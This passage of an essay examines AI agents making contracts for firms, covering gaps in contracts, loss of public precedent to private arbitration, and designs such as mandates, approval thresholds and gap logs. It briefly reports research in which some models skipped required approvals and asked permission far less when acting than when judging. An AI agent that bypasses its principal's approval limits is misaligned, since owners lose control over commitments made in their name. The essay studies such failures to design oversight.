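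A firm could find out more by having its owner review a random sample of the gaps its agents had filled. The owner would see the relevant facts, but not the agent's choice, and decide how to fill each gap. A sample of 100 reviews at 15 euros each would cost 1,500 euros. If the owner chose differently in 30 of them and cared about the difference, the agents would be exercising discretion over things that matter to the owner. To find out whether switching to AI agents had changed anything, the firm would need the same figure for its human buyers.

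None of the studies described here made that comparison in a working business. In Project Deal, people handed over the decisions completely, but only because Anthropic designed it that way. Liu's results show that some models skip required approvals in a simulation, but they provide little evidence of how often firms let agents handle such decisions. A Visa survey reported in PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* found that 53% of American business decision-makers would be willing to let AI agents negotiate prices with other agents, but that figure doesn't measure how many already do.

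In the same survey, 71% of businesses were willing to tailor products and offers specifically to AI agents, which is a hint about Aghion and Tirole's last measure. Sellers try to persuade whoever they believe makes the decision. If mills began to spend more on persuading bakeries' software than on persuading the owners, that would be fairly good evidence that real authority had moved to the software.

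## What happens to public contract law if agents' disputes never reach a court?

If the bakery's owner objects to the substitute, the two firms can ask an AI model to judge the dispute, let whoever controls the escrow decide, or settle it by phone. Any of these may suit them, but nobody will publish the result, so the next mill and bakery to face a port closure will learn nothing from it.

Court rulings are different because others can use them for free. The shipowner and the American government paid for the lawsuit over the Suez Canal detour, and the mill can now use the 1966 ruling to predict that its higher costs probably won't excuse it from its contract. A ruling that guides later cases is called a precedent, and judges may produce too few of them if AI agents' disputes go elsewhere.

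### Who pays for a precedent?

A precedent is what economists call a public good. Any number of firms can rely on it without using it up, and nobody can charge them for it. Suppose a clear ruling on port closures would save each of 10,000 pairs of mills and bakeries 5 euros a year in legal advice and bargaining. The ruling would be worth 50,000 euros a year to the trade, but the pair that fought the case would get only 5 euros of that. With a 60% chance of winning, the bakery should spend at most 510 euros on its dispute. If a ruling costs the two firms 20,000 euros, they will settle, even though the trade would save that much within five months.

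Landes and Posner, in *Legal Precedent*, treat the body of precedents as a stock of capital, like a factory's machinery. These precedents provide information each year and lose value as conditions arise that the judges did not foresee. Precedents therefore have gaps for the same reason contracts do, and only new rulings can fill them.

Private judges could supply some of these rulings. According to FindLaw's summary of Landes and Posner's argument, a competitive market should produce competent and impartial private judges, because both sides have to accept the judge. But a private judge who announces a rule cannot collect payment from everyone who benefits from it, so a purely private system would produce too few rules.

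Precedents also make contracts cheaper to write. Gross (2018), an English appeal judge, quotes an earlier judge, Lord Diplock, as saying that businesses can safely adopt standard terms without negotiating the details only if courts read those terms the same way every time. If AI agents compose new wording for every deal, a ruling on one contract will be a poor guide to the next. But if they copy published terms, and a fingerprint under the Legal Context Protocol shows which deals used them, a single ruling could settle thousands of disputes.

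Hoffman gives another reason why precedents might matter more for AI agents. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared legal interpretation to a chain novel, in which each writer reads the earlier chapters and adds one that fits. Two agents that make a single deal overnight have no past dealings to serve as earlier chapters, so a judge would have to rely on trade practice and court decisions in similar cases.

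### How the law could wear out

The feared process has four steps:

1. Agents settle disputes themselves or take them to private forums, so courts publish fewer rulings.
2. Default rules fall behind the way agents trade.
3. Firms find it harder to predict what a court would decide.
4. More firms tell their agents to avoid the courts, which reduces the number of rulings again.

The comparison with capital suggests that the early stages would be slow. Let K be the number of useful precedents, n the number added each year, and d the share that goes out of date each year. Next year's stock is (1 − d)K + n, and it eventually settles at n/d.

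Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that n is 100 and d is 5%, so the stock is steady at 2,000. If new rulings fall to 50 a year, the stock falls towards 1,000, with about 1,600 useful precedents left after ten years. If AI agents also change commerce so much that precedents go out of date twice as fast, the stock falls towards 500, with about 1,020 left after ten years. The rate at which old rulings lose their relevance may matter as much as the number of new ones.

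The decline in rulings might also correct itself. Firms that cannot predict a ruling find it harder to settle, so judges will have to decide a larger share of the disputes that go to court. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes a year, half of them under contracts that leave disputes to the courts, and judges rule on a fifth of that half, or 100. If the law then becomes less predictable and the share needing a ruling rises from a fifth to 30%, there will be 120 rulings if 40% of disputes are still left to the courts, but only 60 if that figure falls to 20%, in which case the decline continues.

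The loop depends on how readily firms leave the courts when the law becomes uncertain, which seems to be its weakest step. Even if the law were clear, the bakery would avoid court because a lawsuit takes too long and costs more than it could win. An agent might also copy the same arbitration clause into every contract without considering the state of the law. Many cases would then disappear from the courts, but there would be no loop, and clearer law would not bring them back.

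### What private systems may neglect

A private forum serves the parties in front of it. Suppose the substitute flour contains traces of soy, and a model judge decides that it counts as "bread flour". Both firms may be happy with that, but the bakery's customers with soy allergies had no part in the case. A court might not hear from them either, but its ruling would be public, so a regulator or another customer could find it and object.

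The argument that competition keeps private judges impartial depends on both sides choosing the judge. A consumer who accepts a company's standard terms usually has no say in that choice, and a forum that wants more cases has a reason to please the company that sends them. Companies can also learn which customers give up easily. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* cites the law professor Jennifer Oliva on American health insurance. Fewer than 1% of people with denied claims under Affordable Care Act plans appealed in 2023, although most who appealed won. Oliva worries that insurers could use AI to identify the patients least likely to appeal.

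Some legal rules apply whatever the contract says. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that a company cannot remove by contract the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's protection for individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a machine. The clause Hoffman drafted to keep agents' reasoning logs out of disputes has an exception for claims that parties may not waive, such as illegality and unconscionability (terms too unfair for a court to enforce).

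An arbitrator can apply these rules, but an escrow program that checks only whether 100 sacks arrived cannot determine whether the customer meant to order 10. The customer can still sue, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it, and published cases are one way people find out.

### Have American courts stopped deciding cases?

Civil trials in the United States have been declining for decades. *The Vanishing Trial* (Galanter, 2004) found that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. *A Cat without a Grin* (Galanter and Frozena, 2015) reports that federal civil trials fell from 5,802 in 1962 to 3,211 in 2012, even though the courts handled about five times as many cases in 2012. In a sample of large counties, civil trials in state courts fell by 52% between 1992 and 2005.

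George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, follow the federal figures up to 2019:

| Decade | Civil trials | Trials as a share of civil filings | Trials as a share of criminal filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 94,984 | 4.20% | 7.76% |
| 1990s | 64,800 | 2.69% | 9.13% |
| 2000s | 41,355 | 1.62% | 4.21% |
| 2010s | 24,188 | 0.86% | 2.60% |

These figures are weak evidence that people have abandoned the courts. They imply that civil filings rose from roughly 2.3 million in the 1980s to 2.8 million in the 2010s, although that total covers every type of civil case and could hide a fall in commercial ones. Criminal trials also became much rarer, and criminal charges don't go to private arbitration. Arbitration may have contributed to the decline in civil trials, but the general trend must have other causes.

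Fewer trials need not mean fewer precedents either. George and Yoon find that judges decided more than 60% of civil cases before trial, by dismissing them or giving judgment. That figure may include dismissals the parties themselves agreed to. If it does, judges decided closer to half, because dismissals made up 35% of filings and nearly a third of those dismissals were agreed. Even so, judges decided far more cases than the trial rate suggests. Settlements also took longer on average than these early rulings, so George and Yoon think many parties settled after learning something from a judge's decision.

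In *Where have all the trials gone?*, Hadfield (2004) had already raised the possibility that judges were deciding cases at a different stage. Hadfield, who later co-wrote the paper on incomplete contracting and AI alignment, compared the courts' codes for how cases ended in 2000 with the electronic case records. In the most important categories, up to about 70% of the codes were wrong. With the 2000 figures corrected, settlements made up a smaller share of cases than in 1970, and rulings without a trial had replaced trials.

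The comparison is only suggestive because Hadfield could not check the 1970 codes in the same way. If the comparison is right, the decline in trials may even have helped public law, because a judge who dismisses a case is more likely to publish written reasons than one who presides over a jury verdict. Burbank (2004), in *Keeping Our Ambition Under Control*, also questions whether it makes sense to calculate a trial rate from all the cases that courts close. A direct test of the atrophy theory would count the written rulings on contract questions each year and check whether lawyers found them useful, neither of which the trial figures measure.

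### What arbitration did to the law reports

England provides a more direct test, because its rules changed on known dates. In a passage Gross quotes, Diplock says that the uniform readings of standard terms had come largely from "special cases", in which an arbitrator asked a court to decide a point of law from a private dispute. The disputes stayed in arbitration but still produced public precedents.

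Laws passed in 1979 and 1996 limited appeals from arbitrators to the courts, to make awards more final and attract international business. Diplock helped to restrict these appeals. In his lecture *Developing commercial law through the courts*, Thomas (2016), then the most senior judge in England and Wales, called for a new balance between courts and arbitration. The Law Gazette reports that he called the two laws a "wrong turning" and warned that arbitration was seriously impeding the development of commercial law.

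Hew (2016) describes strong responses from Lord Saville and Sir Bernard Eder, two prominent figures in arbitration, though both agreed that developing English commercial law was important. Building, a construction magazine, reports that one critic asked why parties who chose arbitration should have to finance the development of the law. The complaint is reasonable, but people who go to court also pay for rulings that others will use. Even if the critic is right about who should pay, the loss to the law could still be real.

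There was less disagreement about the facts. According to a commentary in the Law Gazette, it was apparently common ground that the growth of arbitration in London had kept complex cross-border disputes out of the law reports. The cause of the fall in appeals is also fairly clear, since the legislation was meant to limit them. It is less clear that the law became worse as a result. Thomas's warning is the judgement of an experienced observer, but it does not measure whether businesses found English law harder to predict.

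British construction law may be a closer parallel to disputes between agents. Parliament gave the industry a fast private procedure called adjudication. Building observes that the specialist law reports then filled with cases about enforcing adjudicators' decisions and the limits of their powers, while important rulings on construction law itself became rare. If that is typical, courts may decide many cases about model judges and escrow but publish very little on what a mill owes a bakery when a port closes.

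The closest American evidence comes from *The Hollowed Out Common Law*, in which Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler (2020) studied rulings on whether contracts accepted online are enforceable. State courts heard a steadily falling share of these cases compared with federal courts, even though US contract law is mostly state law. Judges also came to follow one or a few influential decisions, usually from federal appeals courts, regardless of which state's law applied. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler call this a "tournament effect".

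This result weakens the atrophy argument in one way, because it shows that a few cases can be enough to settle a question. But everyone then depends on those few cases being good ones. The tournament can also mislead people who summarise the law. Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler note that the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has traditionally looked for the majority view among the highest state courts. It will miss much of the current law if it considers only those courts.

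Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler only conjecture that arbitration clauses and bans on group claims held back the law's development by reducing the number of public cases. A Jotwell review of their paper states more firmly that moving consumer disputes out of court has slowed legal understanding of modern contracts. That claim is plausible but goes further than the paper. Nobody can observe which cases people would have brought without those clauses.

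### No ruling yet on a deal between AI agents

No court appears to have ruled on a contract that two modern AI agents made with each other. In October 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* reported that courts had not yet applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* relies on *Quoine*, in which the programs followed fixed rules, and the Air Canada case, in which the customer was a person. FBT Gibbons' *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* discusses a more recent dispute, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which led to an injunction in March 2026 but concerned an AI agent's access to Amazon's website.

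The lack of cases is not yet evidence that public contract law is atrophying. If a case about AI agents took as long as *Quoine*, a deal that went wrong in early 2026 would not lead to a final ruling until late 2028.

The decline of public contract law because agents' disputes never reach a court is a prediction, and nobody has observed it. Researchers and judges have observed a fall in American trials and in English commercial appeals, but both declines began long before AI agents could make contracts.

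### Will agents send more cases to court?

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman expect the opposite problem in their paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. According to the association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they argue that the market is unlikely to develop the missing legal arrangements by itself. Online shopping became reliable because companies built rules around a person who could read terms and agree to them, but agents trade much faster and with far less human involvement. If the companies building these systems don't create new arrangements, courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for people. McCormack and Hoffman expect the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable.

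Courts' early decisions may well be inconsistent, but deciding disputes one at a time is also how courts produce precedents. In a podcast summarised by Consumer Finance Monitor, Hoffman observes that courts have usually adapted existing law to new technology case by case. The summary leaves open whether that will be enough this time. The American Arbitration Association sells private dispute resolution, so it has an interest in disputes being resolved outside court. In its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack says that the association is preparing the expertise, and perhaps new services, that agents' disputes will require.

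FBT Gibbons' *What Epic reveals about agentic commerce* predicts that platform rules, marketplace agreements and payment contracts may resolve the next important disputes before any court does. Both predictions could come true, at different times. An early wave of lawsuits could set the main rules, and companies could then build private systems to avoid a second wave. Given the tournament effect, those early rulings might govern agents' contracts for many years.

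AI could also make suing cheaper. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes AI agents as "consumers of law" that would use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. For example, an agent that bought market data and never received it might try to sue for a refund. Kolt acknowledges that an agent has no legal standing to sue, but suggests that it could get a person to help. An agent's lack of standing hardly matters in the flour case, because the bakery can sue in its own name. If software cut the cost of the bakery's lawsuit from several thousand euros to 200, a 60% chance of winning 850 euros would make it worthwhile.

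Hoffman's essay on the decline of contracts describes something similar for consumers. A New York tenant used ChatGPT to write a legal letter to her landlord and got the building's broken laundry machines repaired. A lawyer's letter used to show that a customer was serious enough to pay for one. Once anyone can produce such a letter for free, companies will look more at whether the customer has filed a complaint or hired a lawyer.

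Hoffman expects companies to respond by making their contracts vaguer in substance and stricter in procedure. An insurer might cover only damage that was "sudden and accidental", which is hard to challenge without knowing all the facts, and reject any claim that arrives after a short deadline. The outcome would then depend more on small claims courts, state regulators and other public bodies that customers can credibly threaten to use. Hoffman doubts that the number of lawsuits will change much overall.

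If this forecast is right, the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the health of contract law. A court that rejects a claim for being late does not explain what "sudden and accidental" means. A ruling on whether a particular leak was sudden also helps later customers less than a ruling on a precise rule would. But the forecast is about companies and consumers, and two businesses whose agents negotiate on equal terms have less reason to write contracts this way.

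Another, simpler reason to doubt the atrophy argument is that most small disputes never reached a court anyway. The businessmen Macaulay interviewed in the 1960s settled theirs by telephone. If a model judge now decides a disagreement over one week's flour, public law loses nothing, because no court would have heard the case.

That seems right for most individual disputes, but small cases can still be important. Lawyers around the world now cite the Air Canada ruling, which was over a small sum. McCormack and Hoffman also discuss group lawsuits over an error that agents repeat in thousands or even millions of transactions. Such a case would be large enough to produce a precedent, but a clause that requires each customer to arbitrate alone would prevent it. These clauses are therefore a bigger threat to public law than cheap model judges that settle disputes nobody would have litigated.

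Private dispute resolution also depends on working courts. The market for private judges that Landes and Posner describe still needs someone to compel an unwilling party to take part. Thomas, quoted by CIArb Singapore, made a related point that successful arbitration centres need strong commercial courts behind them. Arbitration providers therefore have a reason to support the courts, but each would prefer that the others send cases there.

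### Could private systems keep their own precedents?

The cotton industry's tribunals already give written reasons for their decisions. An association of traders can partly solve the public-good problem because its members both pay for the rulings and use them. A platform with 10,000 mills and bakeries could do the same. If a ruling on port closures saved its members 50,000 euros a year, the platform could spend 20,000 euros on a careful decision and recover the money through membership fees.

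Some designs for agent markets include courts of their own. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes separating the powers to write rules, carry out tasks and judge the results, so that no agent checks its own work. Independent verifiers would send difficult cases to a "Judicial DAO", or decentralized autonomous organization, which is a group that makes decisions through rules in blockchain software. The blockchain would permanently record the outcome of each case, and another institution could turn a detected failure into a new rule for every agent in the system.

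This is still a design, which Ruan illustrates with a hypothetical international payment, and Ruan accepts that more work is needed on when participants would have reason to accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate. A permanent list of outcomes is also not enough to create precedents. If the record shows that the mill had to accept 340 euros a tonne for the substitute, another mill can't tell whether the judges cared about the port, the grade or the bakery's usual profit unless they also published their reasons.

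If language models wrote those reasons, shared errors could also weaken the body of precedent. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which agents that draft, interpret and enforce rules all rely on a handful of underlying models. A misreading could then become a precedent that later model judges accept because they would have made the same mistake. Human judges also copy each other's errors, but their backgrounds are more varied, and appeal courts can correct those errors.

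Kolt also draws on the traditional requirements that laws be public, general and reasonably stable. A private system that updated its rules every few hours might respond quickly to events, but a bakery could not plan around rules that changed so often. Secret rulings would be worse. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on past awards, which it has to keep confidential. Those awards already work a little like precedents, but only the arbitrator's developers can study them.

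If a provider published its rulings, competitors could train their own arbitrators on them without paying for the cases. Keeping the rulings secret may give the provider a better arbitrator to sell, but then the bakery's agent can't look up the rule before the port closes.

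## Which rules and designs would keep the decision with people and public institutions?

The bakery's owner can rewrite the agent's mandate at any time, and the two firms can change their contract, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a published ruling before the next port closure. But only a legislature, a court or an arbitration provider can change the default rules or open private rulings to the public.

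### When should an agent ask?

An agent that finds a gap has to weigh a possible mistake against the cost of interrupting someone. Let p be the chance that its choice is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking, including any delay. The agent should ask when

p × L > c.

If asking costs 15 euros, as before, the agent should not ask about a choice with an expected loss of 6 euros. But if accepting the substitute has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost 600 euros in lost customers, the expected loss is 60 euros, so the agent should ask.

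This assumes that the owner always corrects a wrong choice. If the owner corrects only a share h of wrong choices, the condition becomes h × p × L > c, and asking about the substitute is worthwhile only if h exceeds 25%. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and asking costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time, but if asking costs 10, it should never ask.

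The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a manager whose purchasing agents each lack one specification. Each agent can search old orders, ask the manager, or do other work in the meantime. Let r be the chance that the records contain the answer, and a the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

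r × a × (1 − a)^k / (1 − r + r × (1 − a)^k).

With r at 60% and a at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask. An agent with other work may do best to ask early, because the manager can answer while it works.

The agents also compete for the manager's attention. Wang and colleagues show that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. Their policy estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

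In this model, the agent knows which fact is missing and the manager always answers correctly, but the agent in the port closure may not notice that anything is missing.

### Decisions that the owner keeps

One remedy is to list the decisions that the agent may not make alone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Ten models judged whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 scenarios, they also had to carry out the task with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models, when given explicit written rules, followed them with 97.3% to 100% accuracy.

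The bakery's list might include any grade other than the named one, any commitment longer than a month, and any change to the written terms. It won't name every possible event, but "any other grade" covers a substitution whether the cause is a port closure, a strike or a drought.

Agents do not always follow written rules. In Liu's bargaining tests, some skipped required approvals even though they had clear thresholds, so it is safer to have separate software block unapproved deals. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signed mandates that software enforces on each action, although its evaluation is only planned. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register each agent, tie it to an identified person or firm, and check each action against a mandate written partly in code. Actions that are outside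 the mandate's recorded scope or hard to classify would go to a named person.

The mandate should also state what happens if nobody answers. In one example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent must call in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody picks up. Buying nothing is sensible for tickets, but a bakery with no flour can't open, so its mandate could let the agent accept the substitute for one delivery.

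In an August 2026 framework for Australia's industry department, which covers agents working across organisations, Reid and colleagues recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions before they happen. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the minor ones and sends the rest to a person. The sorting is difficult because whether a choice is reversible can change over time. The bakery can return unopened sacks of the wrong flour, but it can't reverse the choice once it has baked with them.

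### A limit on the total

Small losses add up even when the agent is right not to ask about each one. A limit on total losses also protects the owner when the agent's estimates are wrong.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a 600-euro mistake about the substitute at 1% when it is really 10%. It calculates an expected loss of 6 euros, less than the 15 euros it costs to ask, so it never asks. Over 50 such choices, the bakery loses 3,000 euros on average, compared with 750 for asking every time. If the mandate lets the agent leave at most 3,000 euros at stake without review, it has to stop after five choices, when the average loss is 300 euros. The limit has to count the full amount at stake because the agent's estimate of the expected loss from those five choices is only 30 euros.

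The limit must also cover any other agents that the bakery's agent brings in. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a research system in which two agents asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They propose a budget that an agent can divide among its helpers but not exceed, and in their experiments they found no violations when agents delegated work. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a check on both the single deal and the running total that reserves the amount before the deal goes through, so two simultaneous deals can't both use the last of the allowance.

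These designs limit spending or computing, which a program can count. A limit on unreviewed choices is harder to apply because somebody has to recognise each choice and put a value on it. Valuing the choice at the full price of any order that differs from the mandate would be crude, but an agent couldn't easily argue for a lower figure.

### Why approving everything becomes a formality

An owner could avoid these estimates by approving every choice, but people who get too many requests stop reading them. Suppose each request concerns an expected loss of 60 euros and takes 15 euros' worth of the owner's time to review. An owner who gets five requests a day might catch 80% of the mistakes, which is worth 5 × (48 − 15) = 165 euros a day. If 50 requests a day cut that share to 10%, the owner loses 50 × (15 − 6) = 450 euros a day, although the record would show that a person had approved everything.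 These figures are invented, but it is realistic that too many requests make review less effective.

Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's load, slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap, and adding deliberate errors to the queue. If the owner approves 40 of 50 plainly wrong requests, h is about 20% and the approvals aren't worth the effort. Even this test may be too much work for a small bakery, so the agent's supplier would be better placed to run it.

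Blycha and colleagues would narrow an agent's authority, or require a second approver, if the agent sent too many approval requests. Their system would also record who approved each one. That makes it easier to blame someone for a careless approval, but they accept that the system can't control how carefully people consider the requests.

### Time to cancel, and a record of the gaps

A cancellation window lets the owner review a deal after the agents have made it. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who sets a limit of 20,000 dollars by mistake and corrects it to 10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. A second check just before signing would prevent this, and a cancellation window would give the buyer time to withdraw.

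The counterparty bears much of the cost of such a window. If the market price fell by 10 euros a tonne before the window closed, the bakery could cancel, buy elsewhere and save 100 euros at the mill's expense. Allowing cancellation only for reserved decisions, or charging a fee for it, would reduce this problem. The window also has to close before the lorry leaves, and it doesn't help an owner who never hears about the deal.

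A log of every gap the agent filled would help keep the decision with people and public institutions. Reid and colleagues recommend recording both a message and what an agent inferred from it. For the port closure, the entry would list the event, the missing term, the options, the choice and the amount at stake. An agent won't log a gap it doesn't notice, so separate software should also compare each delivery with the order.

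The log could even hurt the owner. If the owner reads it and doesn't object, the mill has a stronger claim that the firms' conduct has changed the contract.

### Clauses for the contract

To address that risk, the contract could state that what the agents accept applies to one delivery only, and that named people at both firms must sign any changes to the terms. Blycha and colleagues include a similar rule, which requires each responsible person's consent to widen an agent's authority.

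Such a clause doesn't always hold. Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets parties require signed changes, but an unsigned change can still operate as a waiver. The clause can also be unfair to a mill that planned its purchases around months of accepted substitutes. Notifying the named people after, say, the third substitute would protect both firms.

The contract can also name its gap-filler. Blycha and colleagues let the parties choose a person, a particular model or a combination to apply open-ended terms such as "reasonable", and decide how much weight the answer carries. This goes further than a clause that only names a model to interpret the contract. For the flour, the firms could agree on three steps:

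1. If the amount at stake is below 100 euros, the two agents may settle the matter for that delivery.
2. Above that amount, one named person at each firm must agree before the lorry is due to leave.
3. If they don't agree in time, the mill sends the next grade down at a discount of 60 euros a tonne, and a named arbitrator can adjust the price later.

In the week of the closure, the third step keeps the full joint gain of 800 euros and leaves only its division in dispute. Stopping deliveries until the firms agreed would lose the 800 euros. A pause therefore better suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to renew the contract.

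These steps need a trigger that a program can recognise, such as a delivery that doesn't match the named grade. Otherwise the mill's agent could treat the substitute as ordinary performance and never start the process. A large mill could also insist on an arbitrator who usually favours mills.

A duty to renegotiate is a weaker alternative. Since 2016, article 1195 of the French Civil Code has let a party request new terms if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly and the party had not accepted that risk. The party must keep performing during the talks, and if the talks fail, a judge can revise or end the contract. The talks might outlast a week-long closure. Two agents could also satisfy a bare duty to negotiate by each making one unacceptable offer, so the duty should require named people to take part.

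### New default rules

Parties who never think about these clauses could still benefit from better defaults. One proposal would bind a principal only to deals within its agent's stated mandate. At present, a limit the bakery sets for its agent doesn't protect the bakery if the mill can't see it. The proposed rule would be fair only if the mill could check the agent's authority before signing.

If the mill knew the limit, it would have a reason to charge the full 420 euros. Blycha and colleagues mention that a cryptographic proof could show that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit. But a mill could work out the limit by requesting proofs at 410, 415, 420 and 425 euros, so the system should allow only one check, at the final price.

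Withdrawing an agent's authority raises a similar problem. Blycha and colleagues explain that a principal can remain liable to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended. Their system would immediately tell registered counterparties about the withdrawal. A contract could treat that message as notice, but notice to everyone else might require legislation.

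A mandate-based default could also reward principals for writing vague mandates. The bakery could accept the substitute, find cheaper flour the next day, and claim that its agent had no authority over grades. Courts could discourage this by interpreting an unclear mandate against the principal who wrote it.

Another default, called a penalty default, would push parties to name a gap-filler. If they named nobody, for example, any departure from the written terms would need approval from a person at each firm. This would fail if agents ignored the penalty, as they may well do. A required field in the standard documents that agents exchange would be more reliable, because software can block the process until the field is filled. But sellers would probably name a private forum, which would move still more disputes out of public courts.

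### Keeping some answers public

Publishing awards would offset part of that loss. Arbitration providers could remove the parties' names and publish the facts, the disputed wording and the reasons. The International Chamber of Commerce, a major provider, has had a policy since 2019 of publishing awards after at least two years unless a party objects. Providers have to edit the awards, and parties who value secrecy lose some of it. In a small trade, competitors may recognise the firms even without their names. If parties can object freely, the most informative awards may stay secret.

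Published arbitration awards don't bind courts or other arbitrators. Section 69 of England's Arbitration Act 1996 lets a party appeal to a court on a question of law, with the other side's agreement or the court's permission. Parties can exclude this right, and several large arbitration institutions exclude it in their rules.

A compromise would let a court set a precedent for other firms on an important question without changing the award, so the bakery and the mill would keep their quick, final result. A levy of one euro on each of 20,000 private cases would pay for a 20,000-euro ruling. But neither firm would have much reason to argue the point well once its own result was final, so the court might need to appoint lawyers for both sides.

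Cheap public tribunals would help in disputes over a few hundred euros. They already exist in Canada and the European Union, but a tribunal for agents' deals would have to decide within days and publish short reasons for its decisions. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost. Agents could also flood the tribunal with claims, so it should require the principal to confirm each one and group disputes over the same clause.

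### Which measures are in use?

Firms already use the simpler controls. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's software negotiates with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Most of the evidence for the other measures comes from simulations or contracts between people.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on price and quantity | Principal | In commercial use |
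| Approval for risky actions | Principal | In use, especially in coding tools |
| Limit on total unreviewed choices | Principal | Spending limits tested, but not limits on discretion |
| Cancellation windows and gap logs | Counterparty for windows, principal for logs | Recommended in the August 2026 framework |
| Named gap-filler | Both firms | Arbitration clauses are common; automatic evaluation is still experimental |
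| No change through agents' conduct | Party that relied on the conduct | Similar clauses are common, but untested for AI agents |
| Mandate-based and gap-filler defaults | Counterparty, or parties that stay silent | On paper only |
| Published awards | Providers and parties | In use at some institutions |
| Court review of legal questions | Parties and courts | In use in England, with an opt-out |
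| Cheap public tribunals | Taxpayers | In use, but not designed for agents |

Blycha and colleagues have not yet shown that the Autonomy Under Law Architecture reduces harm. They are running simulations but haven't published the results. Most of them work for a company that has applied for patents on the system, which gives them an interest in its adoption. They acknowledge that its benefits would depend on how many participants registered.

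### The case for leaving it to the market

Firms have good reasons to control their own agents even when the law doesn't require it. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. They also argue that the debate relies too much on legislation, because contracts can divide responsibility in far more detail. The framework by Reid and colleagues identifies problems that no single firm can solve but makes no policy recommendations.

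Compulsory approval could also remove much of the benefit of using agents. If each approval cost 15 euros, no deal worth less than that to the buyer would go ahead, so the first to be lost would be the small deals that only agents make affordable.

Waiting for the owner can cost more than a mistake. Suppose the port closes at night, and waiting creates a 40% chance of missing the last lorry. The substitute would gain the bakery 400 euros, so waiting costs 0.4 × 400 = 160 euros on average. That is more than the expected loss of 60 euros from a wrong choice, so the agent should accept the substitute without asking.

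These arguments are convincing for mandates and approvals inside a firm. The bakery pays for its own mistakes and knows better than a legislator how much its flour matters to it. The arguments are less convincing for consumers who can't choose the forum. They are also less convincing for published rulings, because a firm that pays for a ruling gets only a small part of the benefit. Public rules should therefore concentrate on access to tribunals, publication and court review, and leave most decisions about when an agent should ask to the firms that use it.
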